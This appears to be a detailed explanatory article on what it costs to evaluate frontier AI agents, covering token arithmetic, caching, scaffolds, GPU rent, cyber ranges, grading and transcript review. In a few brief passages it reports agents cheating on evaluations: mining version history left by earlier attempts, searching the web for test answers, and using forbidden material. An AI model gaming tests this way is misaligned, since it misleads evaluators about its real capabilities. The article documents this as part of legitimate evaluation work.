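# What it costs to test the capabilities of frontier AI models

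## What a capability evaluation consists of and what it pays for

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair a faulty program or break into a simulated computer network. Evaluators separately assess what a model tends to do when nobody steers it and how well its safeguards hold against people who try to get round them. The most advanced models, called frontier models, are the expensive ones to test because they can do work that takes a skilled person hours or days, and the surest way to find out whether a model can do such work is to let it try. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol in which a model's score helps determine whether its developer can safely store it, use it in-house, release it or build a stronger version.

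Developers run these tests on their own models, and several governments have set up institutes to run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests models in areas such as chemistry, biology and the ability to work without supervision. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has evaluated frontier models with leading US developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the European Union, the AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for those developers requires reproducible evaluations. The UK, the US and the EU also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and has published a joint guide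 for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

Evaluators outside government include non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI, private assessors such as the security firm Irregular, and university groups. One university group, led from Princeton, runs a public comparison of agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes that comparison and its costs in unusual detail.

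### From the choice of tasks to the report

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a new model handles software security. It has to define that capability precisely, then find or build tasks that measure it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to survey the public test sets first. Some will be too easy to distinguish the best models, some may have leaked into the models' training data, and some will need more labour or computing than the evaluator has. The institute ends up with a suite, a fixed set of tasks it can give to many models.

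One task in the suite might require the model to repair a program that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty, much like an example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Building such a task takes much more work than describing it. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer-use tasks, every task needs a goal, realistic files, a working computer environment and a final state that a grader can score. Anthropic adds that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and recommends a reference solution to prove that the task is solvable. Many evaluators also want a human baseline, a measurement of how long skilled people take or how well they do. Task lengths can vary widely. METR planned its 2024 suite in levels that ranged from tasks of one to four minutes of human time to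 tasks of 64 to 256 hours.

An evaluation also needs software that lets the model act, because a model on its own only takes in and returns text. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools such as a command line, manages its memory and passes on its commands. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can work through a task in many steps. Evaluators usually run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake or an attack can do no harm outside. Every attempt (one run of one agent on one task) should start from a clean copy of the sandbox. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the version history that earlier attempts had left behind. All this takes engineering time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the purpose, setting up a single existing test set could take a person-week, and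 running its attempts one after another could take weeks. Their system therefore spreads attempts over hundreds of virtual machines.

A fair test also needs some tuning beforehand, which evaluators call elicitation, because a clumsy prompt or a poor scaffold can hide an ability that the model has. METR's practical standard is to stop tuning when another team could not rapidly and predictably get better results from the same model. The tuning must use different tasks from those behind the reported score. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. The Network's guide deals mainly with question-and-answer tests, though the Network considers many of its practices applicable to agents. The split matters for budgets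 because, with 75% of the tasks in the tuning set, one pass over that set takes three times as many attempts as one pass over the final set, and tuning seldom stops after one pass.

Then the institute runs the agent. It sets a token budget, the most tokens the agent may use in one attempt before the software stops it. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and it is the unit in which models read and write text and providers charge for it. Some evaluators cap steps, hours or dollars instead. As AISI explains, such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but evaluators who use them assume that a larger allowance would not have changed the result much. Sensible evaluators make a few attempts to find bugs before they pay for the full run. They also plan several attempts at each task, since the same agent with the same instructions can succeed once and fail the next time.

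The three forms of grading differ widely in cost. For the login flaw, a program can quickly and cheaply check that the repaired software rejects an empty password. For a written analysis, evaluators often use a second model with a marking scheme, which costs more and needs calibration against human judgement. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they remain the standard that the other graders have to match. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should look for the reservation in the database.

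Someone then has to read the transcripts, the complete records of each attempt, because scores can be too low or too high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic measured 95% after a researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks, and after a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. Scores can be too high when agents cheat or test data leaks. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching the web for the test set and its answers instead of solving the task. They also found a leak of test data in one scaffold after spending a significant sum on running it, and had to discard those results. METR's protocol has a person read every attempt that fell short of full marks. That is hard to sustain when an evaluation yields thousands of transcripts, as in AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*,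 so evaluators increasingly have models scan the transcripts and check a sample by hand.

The last step is the report, which should give the score with its margin of error, and enough detail about the model version, scaffold and settings for somebody else to repeat the test. AISI would also include the token budget. Its paper *More compute, more capability* argues that nobody can interpret an agent's score without knowing how much computing the agent was allowed to use.

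### One short answer against hundreds of calls

A multiple-choice test doesn't need most of this. The model receives a question and a few options and returns a letter, which a program compares with the answer key. Each question takes one call to the model and a few hundred tokens, requires no sandbox, and costs almost nothing to grade.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and issues a command, the scaffold executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which issues the next command. The loop is expensive because a model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally resends the whole history each time. Suppose a task needs 100 calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and so on up to 100,000 on the last. That adds up to about 5 million tokens, although the full history is only 100,000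 tokens long. Providers charge less for text that their systems have already processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap by running eight models on 500 real software repairs, four times each, and comparing the token counts with those of two simpler kinds of coding task. The repairs used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round conversation about code. The repeated input accounted for most of the difference. These multiples depend on the tasks compared and the single scaffold used, so they are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

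The number of calls also varies a good deal. A representative repair that Bai and colleagues trace took 31 rounds. Agents that operate desktop software by looking at the screen and clicking need more. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a data set for testing automated graders, the median attempt took 121 steps and the longest took 358. Evaluators cannot safely cut such attempts short. On the hard web-browsing tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% with an allowance of 100 steps and 76.5% with 200, and its score was still rising at the largest allowance tested.

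### The cost formula

The costs of all these steps fit into one line:

**C = F + M × N × K × (T × p + e + g)**

C is the total cost, and F is the fixed cost, which the evaluator pays however many attempts it runs. Everything after the plus sign is the running cost, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the average cost of an attempt. The values in the table are invented round numbers.

| Term | What it stands for | Invented value |
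|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed cost: task building, human baselines, staff | $100,000 |
| M | Configurations | 5 |
| N | Tasks | 100 |
| K | Attempts per task | 4 |
| T | Tokens per attempt | 5 million |
| p | Average price per token | $1 per million |
| e | Environment or GPU cost per attempt | $2 |
| g | Grading cost per attempt | $1 |

Testing five configurations on 100 tasks, with four attempts at each task, takes 2,000 attempts. Each attempt costs $5 in tokens, $2 for the environment and $1 for grading, or $8 in all. The running cost is therefore $16,000, which brings the total to $116,000.

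If the institute makes eight attempts per task instead of four, the number of attempts doubles to 4,000 and the running cost doubles to $32,000. Doubling either the number of tasks or the number of configurations instead would have the same effect. Doubling all three multiplies the running cost by eight, to $128,000, which takes it above the fixed cost. Doubling T or p has a smaller effect, because they multiply each other but not e or g. If attempts use twice as many tokens, the token cost doubles from $10,000 to $20,000, but the running cost rises only from $16,000 to $26,000. The larger the share of the running cost that goes to tokens, the closer the running cost comes to doubling.

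For comparison, a multiple-choice test with the same 2,000 attempts, at 500 tokens each, would use 1 million tokens and cost one dollar to run.

A configuration is one combination of model version, scaffold and settings, so three models with two scaffolds and two token budgets give an M of 12. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an overview of published evaluation costs, similarly notes that an agent test rarely measures a model in isolation. Tuning and debugging runs cost as much per attempt as any others, so the estimate should include them. T is an average over all attempts, including failures, and p is an average over types of token that providers price very differently. In most tests e covers little more than the rent of a virtual machine, but when the agent's task is to train a model, GPU time can become the largest item. Staff who read transcripts fit the formula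 least well. Their work grows with the number of attempts, but their salaries belong in F because the institute pays them by the month.

The fixed cost per model, F divided by the number of models tested, falls each time the institute reuses a suite, because it doesn't have to pay for the tasks and human baselines again. This saving lasts only until the best models have nearly solved the suite and the institute has to replace it. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software repair tasks that Bai and colleagues used, rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year.

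## The token bill for one attempt

The token cost of one attempt is T × p, where T is the number of tokens the model processes and p is their average price. T is usually much larger than the number of tokens in the transcript, and p is usually much lower than the list price. In a 400-step attempt, the model may process 200 times as many tokens as the transcript contains, at an average price of about a sixteenth of the list price for input.

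### How the tokens add up

The scaffold resends the whole history at each step, so the number of processed tokens grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds *a* tokens, the model processes *a* × S × (S + 1)/2 input tokens over S steps, or about *a* × S²/2 when S is large. An attempt of 400 steps that adds 500 tokens at each step contains 200,000 distinct tokens, but the model processes about 40 million. With 800 steps, the text would double and the processed tokens would quadruple to about 160 million.

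Real steps add unequal amounts, and text an agent reads early adds more to the bill than text it reads late, because the scaffold resends it at every later step. If the agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 10 of 400, the scaffold sends that file another 390 times, which adds 3.9 million tokens. The same file opened at step 390 adds only 100,000. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a study of more than 20,000 attempts at software tasks with open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download and run). Some agents received a package of relevant code in advance so that they would search less. Those agents issued 18–34% fewer read and search commands, but their attempts cost 33–42% more, even with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, and they didn't measurably fix more faults.

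*TraceLab* (2026) describes 4,265 sessions of everyday programming work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. *TokTier* (2026) reanalyses those sessions and reports that the median Claude Code step sent about 126,000 tokens that the provider had already processed and only 857 new ones.

The history must fit within the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Evaluators therefore use compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of an attempt with a summary so the agent can keep working. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) trigger compaction when the history passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models they tested.

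Compaction also changes how the cost grows. If each summary takes up 10,000 tokens, the history climbs from 10,000 to 130,000, drops back and climbs again. Its average length stays near 70,000 tokens however long the attempt lasts, so the total is roughly 70,000 × S, and doubling the steps only doubles the tokens. In the 400-step example there is one compaction, at step 260, which reduces the total from 40 million to about 23 million tokens. Over 4,000 steps the total would be about 280 million instead of 4 billion. (All of this is arithmetic, with the summary length as an assumption.)

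McFadyen and colleagues count all of the tested model's input and output against the token budget, including the reasoning it writes before it answers, but not the tokens of any model that grades the result. Repeated input therefore counts each time. By the sums above, at 500 tokens per step, a budget of 100 million tokens lasts about 630 steps without compaction and about 1,450 with it. The agent would have produced or read only about 0.3 million distinct tokens in the first case and 0.7 million in the second.

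### Why the average price is so low

Providers charge most for output, because the model has to generate it one token at a time. They charge less for input and least for cached input. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider keeps the intermediate results of its computation on a text. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can load those results instead of computing them again.

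Anthropic's *Pricing* lists four prices that matter for an agent on Claude Opus 5.5, one of its strongest models in late 2026. A million tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 as input stored in the cache for five minutes, $0.20 as input read from the cache, and $20 as output. The table shows what the 400-step attempt costs at these prices if the model writes 100 of the 500 tokens added at each step, the cache never expires and no compaction takes place.

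| Type of token | Quantity | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.2 million | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Repeated input | 39.9 million | $159.60 | $7.98 |
| Output | 0.04 million | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Total | 40.1 million | $161.20 | $9.78 |

Caching reduces the bill by 94% and brings the average price to about $0.24 per million tokens, although ordinary input costs at least $4. The bill depends heavily on the size of the caching discount. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cached text on most of its models, but a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The same attempt would cost $22.20 on the older Opus 4.6, which has list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output and the usual one-tenth rate for cached text.

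The example favors caching because the attempt is long and the model writes little. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents program the rules of games, Claude Opus 5 took about 52 steps per task and used, on average, 5.1 million cached tokens, 280,000 new ones and 74,000 tokens of output. At Opus 5.5's prices, this would cost about $3.90, or $0.71 per million tokens (calculated by treating all the new input as stored in the cache). Output would be the largest item, at $1.48. The cached share of input ranged from 53% to 97% across all the configurations in that test, so an evaluator cannot safely apply one agent's average price to another.

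In the programming sessions that *TraceLab* collected, about 96% of the input tokens came from the cache. According to *TokTier*, those cached tokens accounted for 59.5% of the spending. Cheap tokens can still dominate a bill when there are enough of them, as Bai and colleagues also found when they broke down the cost of repairs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lumer and colleagues measured how much caching saves by having four models answer research questions using web searches. Caching reduced the cost by 78–81% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only by 28–41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

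Caching also fails easily. A changing timestamp at the top of the prompt makes everything after it count as new text, and a change in the list of available tools can do the same. Long gaps between steps also reduce caching. In the *TraceLab* data, the cached share of a step averaged 96% when less than a minute had passed since the previous one, 70% after five to fifteen minutes and 17% after more than an hour. If an agent waits ten minutes for a program to finish, the evaluator may have to pay for its whole history again. At the end of the 400-step example, that would cost $1.00 instead of $0.04. Anthropic offers an hour of storage, but putting text into the cache then costs twice the input price.

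Compaction has a hidden cost for the same reason. When the software deletes something from the history, the model has to process all the text after the deletion again at full price. Yang and colleagues calculate that deleting 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them saves money only if more than 45 further calls follow, assuming that cached tokens cost one-tenth of the full price and that the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

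In experiments, agents often behaved differently and took more steps when their history was compacted. Replacing the history with a model-written summary raised the cost by 22% and 28% for two models and lowered it by 19% for a third. A simpler method, which blanks out all but the ten latest command outputs, roughly doubled the cost for the first two models, although it would have saved 19–25% without a cache discount. Compaction is unavoidable once the history outgrows the context window, but it doesn't reliably lower the cost of attempts that fit within the window.

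Anthropic also takes 50% off input and output prices for requests sent in batches, which it may process with a delay. This hardly helps an agent, because each request depends on the result of the one before, so a 400-step attempt would need 400 batches in a row. Anthropic's hosted agent service has no batch mode. The discount is more useful for multiple-choice tests, where all the questions can be sent together, and for grading finished transcripts with a model.

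### What single attempts have cost

Published costs fit these calculations fairly well. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular gave agents unusually large token budgets because recent models keep solving more tasks as the budget grows. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its attempts cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The average can be far below the maximum because an agent that succeeds early doesn't use its whole budget.

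Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Its average cost per attempt was under $1 on the easier challenges, up to $20 on the medium ones and most of the hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

AISI has also published costs for a much longer task, a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing an agent's security skills. This one simulates a company's network of about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on AISI's reports. The agent starts on a machine inside the network, without passwords or special privileges. It has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from one group of machines to the next, take over the system the company uses to build its software, and then copy an internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would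 need about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of 100-million-token attempts on its ranges. The averages per million tokens are arithmetic.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | roughly $85 | $0.85 |
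| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | an estimated $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.012 |

AISI calculated the figures for the open-weight models from their developers' advertised prices, but it ran the models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than either Opus.

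A fairer comparison uses shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The savings are still large, but an institute that has to test a particular closed model cannot substitute a cheaper one.

The $85 figure only makes sense if most of the tokens came from the cache. At Opus 4.6's list prices, 100 million tokens would cost $500 as ordinary input and $50 if all were read from the cache. A mix of 95.5 million cached tokens, 4 million new input tokens and half a million output tokens would cost $85.25, with the new input billed at the cache-storage price. AISI hasn't published the actual mix, but the cached share in this example is about the same as in the programming sessions in *TraceLab*.

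### The estimate of $12,500

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gives a far higher figure for the same range, The Last Ones. It puts the cost of Claude Mythos Preview's ten attempts at $125,000, or $12,500 each. In April 2026 the model, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, became the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of the ten attempts.

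Crosley repeated the figure, even in a headline, and later withdrew it. He points out that $12,500 for 100 million tokens is $125 per million, which was Mythos Preview's list price for output. Its input price was $25 per million. The estimate therefore prices every token in the budget as output.

An agent that resends its history could not use its token budget that way, because whatever the model writes at one step becomes input at every later step until compaction removes it. Even if all 100 million tokens had been uncached input, the attempt would have cost $2,500.

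AISI's own costs allow a better estimate. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6 for both input and output. Assuming the same token mix and cache discount, scaling up AISI's $85 cost with Opus 4.6 gives about $425, and the popular figure is 29 times that amount.

The token mix is the weakest part of this calculation, since a different model may write more. If Mythos Preview had written 5 million tokens in an attempt, ten times as many as in the mix above, and all but 4 million of the rest had come from the cache, the attempt would still have cost just under $1,000. An attempt that finished the range early would have cost less. Crosley found no published price for any attempt that completed The Last Ones, so a few hundred dollars remains an estimate, though a much better founded one. For ten attempts, an evaluator should have budgeted thousands of dollars rather than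 $125,000.

### The same tasks with a different scaffold

The scaffold affects both T and p because it determines how many steps the agent takes, how much text each step adds and how well the cache works. Bandel and colleagues used Exgentic, a system that connects different agents to the same tests, to compare five agents and five models on six sets of tasks, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). The tasks included software repair, customer service and research. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the comparison cost $22,000 and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, which it treats as evidence that the scaffold is a major driver of cost.

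That reading probably gives the scaffold too much of the credit, because the configurations differed in their models as well. The Exgentic team's launch post, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, gives separate figures for the five configurations with the highest scores:

| Scaffold | Model | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
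| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

With Opus 4.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 2.3 times as much as the cheapest. With the ReAct + Shortlisting scaffold, changing the model from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5 multiplied the cost by 5.7. Together, these differences produce a 13-fold spread in cost among these five configurations. Lower-ranked configurations may differ more, so scaffolds could affect cost more across the whole comparison. Still, an evaluator who keeps the model fixed should not expect a 33-fold saving from a better scaffold.

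A cheaper scaffold can also lower the score. In the table, the scaffold that more than halved the cost with Opus 4.5 also lowered its success rate by 11 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that general-purpose scaffolds cost less than ones designed for a particular test in 20 of 24 comparisons but were substantially less accurate. In a capability evaluation, the savings may not justify the loss of accuracy.

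Most of the difference in tokens seems to come from how many times an agent rereads its history. In *GameLogicBench*, Qwen 3.8 Max made a median of 53.5 tool calls per session in Claude Code and 20 in Codex. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) compares six combinations of model and scaffold on the same programming work. Total input varied almost 13-fold, from about 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, while the largest amount of text in a single call varied less than twofold.

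Comparing such totals takes care because Codex includes cached text in its reported input, whereas Claude Code lists it separately. Attempts run side by side on one server can also reuse each other's cached text. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, this reuse made working with the package of relevant code look only 8% more expensive than working without it, when the real difference was 36%.

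Token use still varies when the model, scaffold and task are the same. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a 1.34-fold spread in token use when agents repeat a task with identical instructions. Among the repairs that Bai and colleagues studied, the most expensive of four attempts cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones, by 20–54% in the Exgentic comparison. A pilot run on tasks the model can already solve will therefore tend to underestimate the bill for harder tasks.

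## GPU time, test environments, grading and staff

Besides tokens, an evaluator pays for the machines the agents work on (e in the cost formula), for grading (g), and for the people who build and maintain the tests (most of F). The machines cost the most when the agent has to train AI models, because training needs GPUs, the processors used for heavy AI computation, which rent for dollars an hour.

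### When the agent trains models

Developers use such tests to judge how far their models could speed up AI research. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset. The agent receives the data, trains its own models and submits a file of predictions. It has up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU, so a single pass over the test takes up to 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU hours.

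Those GPU hours set a minimum cost, which the evaluator would pay even if tokens were free. The evaluator pays for the GPU even while it sits idle and the agent works out its next command. A faster model doesn't reduce this cost much if it uses the time it saves to run more training.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes that an A10 rents for $1.50 an hour, or $2,700 per pass. That is roughly half the total of about $5,500 per pass once calls to o1-preview, the strongest model in the original test, are included. The assumed rent may be too low, since the machine also had 36 processor cores and 440 GB of memory. Chan and colleagues normally made three passes per configuration, but 36 with GPT-4o in its best scaffold. If every attempt had lasted the full 24 hours, those 36 passes would have taken 64,800 GPU hours and cost $97,200 at $1.50 an hour (arithmetic).

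GPT-4o benefited little from that hardware. It won a medal in 9.1% of the competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences are within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, it never tried to use the second GPU. An evaluator could have saved money by leaving the GPU out, but would have had to pay for the comparison to find that out. The result may not hold for models that plan their training better.

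*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours per paper and the same type of GPU. The GPU time comes to 240 hours, or $360. Model calls cost far more, at about $400 per attempt with OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading added $1,320, which brings one pass to about $9,700. Each agent also received $1,000 of credit for experiments that call OpenAI's models, so 20 attempts could have cost up to another $20,000. In a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, the grader reads the agent's code, but nobody runs it. This variant needs no GPU and roughly halves the cost of model calls, but its scores correlate only weakly with those of the full test.

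METR's RE-Bench has fewer tasks but uses much more powerful GPUs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes it as seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, each task uses between one and six H100s, which rent for about $2.50 an hour each. One pass therefore takes between 56 H100-hours, if every task uses one GPU, and 336, if every task uses six.

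| Test | Limits for one pass | GPU hours | GPU rent | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 tasks, 24 hours, one A10 | 1,800 | $2,700 | about $2,800 with o1-preview |
| RE-Bench (2024) | 7 tasks, 8 hours, one to six H100s | 56–336 | $140–840 | depends on the model |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 tasks, 12 hours, one A10 | 240 | $360 | about $8,000 with o1 |
| ResearchGym (2026) | 5 tasks, 24 hours, one small GPU | 120 | $180 | up to $50 |

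(The rents are arithmetic at the two hourly prices above, with the A10 price for ResearchGym.)

The first three rows are out of date, because later models have long overtaken o1 and its contemporaries. They still show that the number of tasks and the time limit determine the GPU bill, and evaluators choose both. ResearchGym, a newer test, deliberately keeps the bill small. Its agents have to propose a research idea, train models and beat published results, with $10 of model calls and at most 24 hours on one GPU per task. Three passes would cost about $690 in all.

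METR built a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that six models worked on the problem separately, each with an allowance of up to $10,000. One attempt could therefore cost as much as a full run of PaperBench. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, after human contributors had found most of the easy gains. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to gain each further percentage point of speed, which costs around $2,500 at $150 an hour. By that very uncertain estimate, the allowance would have paid for people to gain about four percentage points.

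### Hosting a large open-weight model

Evaluators reach most models through a provider's service and pay by the token. They can instead rent GPUs to run an open-weight model themselves, paying by the hour even when the model is idle.

The model's parameters have to fit into the GPUs' memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the parameters alone need 13 GPUs. Servers usually come with eight GPUs each, so the evaluator rents two servers and uses the remaining 280 GB for the histories of the attempts in progress. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the 16 GPUs cost $40 an hour, or $6,720 a week.

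Whether that is a good price depends on how many attempts the servers can handle at once. To match GLM-5.2's advertised price of $46 per 100-million-token attempt, an evaluator running it on the servers in the example would have to finish an attempt every 70 minutes. To match DeepSeek V4-Pro's price of $1.19, it would have to finish 34 an hour. An attempt of 1,450 steps takes about ten hours at 25 seconds per step, so matching DeepSeek's price means running 340 attempts at once. The model size, the rent and the time per step are assumptions. An institute with a few hundred attempts to run probably can't keep its GPUs that busy, though a provider with thousands of customers can.

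The better reason to self-host is control. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's parameters without notice but keep its name. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, could by default supply versions of the same model with parameters rounded to different precisions. An evaluator who runs the model knows which version produced the score and doesn't have to send confidential tasks to an outside company.

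The way a model is hosted can limit an evaluation even when money doesn't. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) say they ran only some of their cyber tests because of the "specifics" of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on one test of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The two institutes first published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so they may not have run the model on their own machines.

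### Environments that have to keep running

An ordinary virtual machine costs cents an hour, but each attempt at a cyber range needs its own network of them. The Last Ones has about 20 computers, so running ten attempts at once takes about 200 machines. If each machine rents for $0.10 an hour and an attempt lasts ten hours, the network costs $20 per attempt. That is about a quarter of what AISI paid for tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, but 17 times the price of the tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

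Evaluators cannot seal off every environment from the internet. PaperBench's agents have to download software and data, so Starace and colleagues ban certain websites for each paper and search the logs for visits to them.

The software that starts, supplies and deletes these machines takes substantial work to build. Kapoor and colleagues found nothing suitable, so they wrote their own, and in the process fixed bugs in two widely used programs, one that records calls to models and one that connects to different providers. They warn that scaffolds can fail without anyone noticing, which lowers the model's score.

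Infrastructure failures waste more machine time when attempts are long. Suppose, as an invented example, that the infrastructure has a 1% chance of failing in any hour and the evaluator has to restart a failed attempt from the beginning. A 24-hour attempt would then take 27 machine hours on average, including the lost ones, which is 14% more than it would take without failures. A 100-hour attempt, the length that Chan and colleagues tried with GPT-4o, would take 173 hours, or 73% more. Saving the machine's state every hour would avoid most of this loss, provided the scaffold can resume from a saved state.

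Published failure rates are scarce. Kwa and colleagues planned eight attempts per task for each agent and lost a small number to infrastructure faults. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports environment errors in roughly 40% of attempts on CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, a set of web tasks. If every such error had spoiled the attempt, an evaluator would have needed about 1.67 attempts for each clean one. Many of the errors probably did no harm, because agents often work around them.

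Evaluators have to decide which failures justify a rerun. In MLE-bench, agents sometimes filled the machine's disk or memory, which ended the attempt early. Such a mistake should count against the agent, but in the log it can look much like a fault in the evaluator's machine. Evaluators inflate the score if they rerun these attempts and lower it if they count real infrastructure faults as failures.

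A provider's limits on API requests can also stop a test. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't finish its attempts because of Anthropic's rate limits.

### What each kind of grading costs

MLE-bench uses the cheapest kind of grading, a program that compares the agent's predictions with the right answers and looks up which medal the score would have earned in the original competition. Running it costs almost nothing, but the team first had to rebuild each competition's scoring rules and, where Kaggle had never released the test data, set aside part of the training data instead.

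PaperBench needs much more. When an agent finishes, its code runs again from the start on a fresh machine with a GPU, so that the agent cannot just type in the expected results. This step had a limit of 12 hours, but the agents' code ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. An agent that reproduced a paper's experiments would need far more time, so this cost should rise as models improve.

A grader then checks the result against a marking scheme with an average of 416 criteria per paper. Human experts took tens of hours to grade one submission. At $100 an hour, 30 hours would cost $3,000. Starace and colleagues tested six models with three attempts at each of 20 papers, which produced 360 submissions. Grading them all at 30 hours each would take one person more than five years. They therefore built a grader that uses a language model and compared several models in that role. The F1 score in the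 table measures agreement with human graders. A perfect grader would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.

| Model used as grader | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the grader because o1 cost more than 12 times as much and was hardly more accurate. The cost is still high, at $66 per submission, because the grader judges every criterion separately, rereading the paper, the marking scheme and up to ten of the agent's files each time. This adds up to about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per submission. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the same tokens would cost $240, or $120 with the batch discount, and caching could lower that further. Starace and colleagues also report early results from a grader that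 costs a tenth as much as the o3-mini one.

Starace and colleagues had to grade replications of five papers by hand to calibrate the model grader. They still consider the grader less accurate than an expert, and it can give the same submission different grades.

### Reading the transcripts

The price of reading transcripts depends mostly on who or what reads them. The cheapest check is a program that searches for something specific. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 attempts for banned web addresses, reviewed the hits by hand, and gave zero to the ten attempts that had used forbidden material. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o look for broken rules and used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' code with 50 public solutions per competition. They found no cheating.

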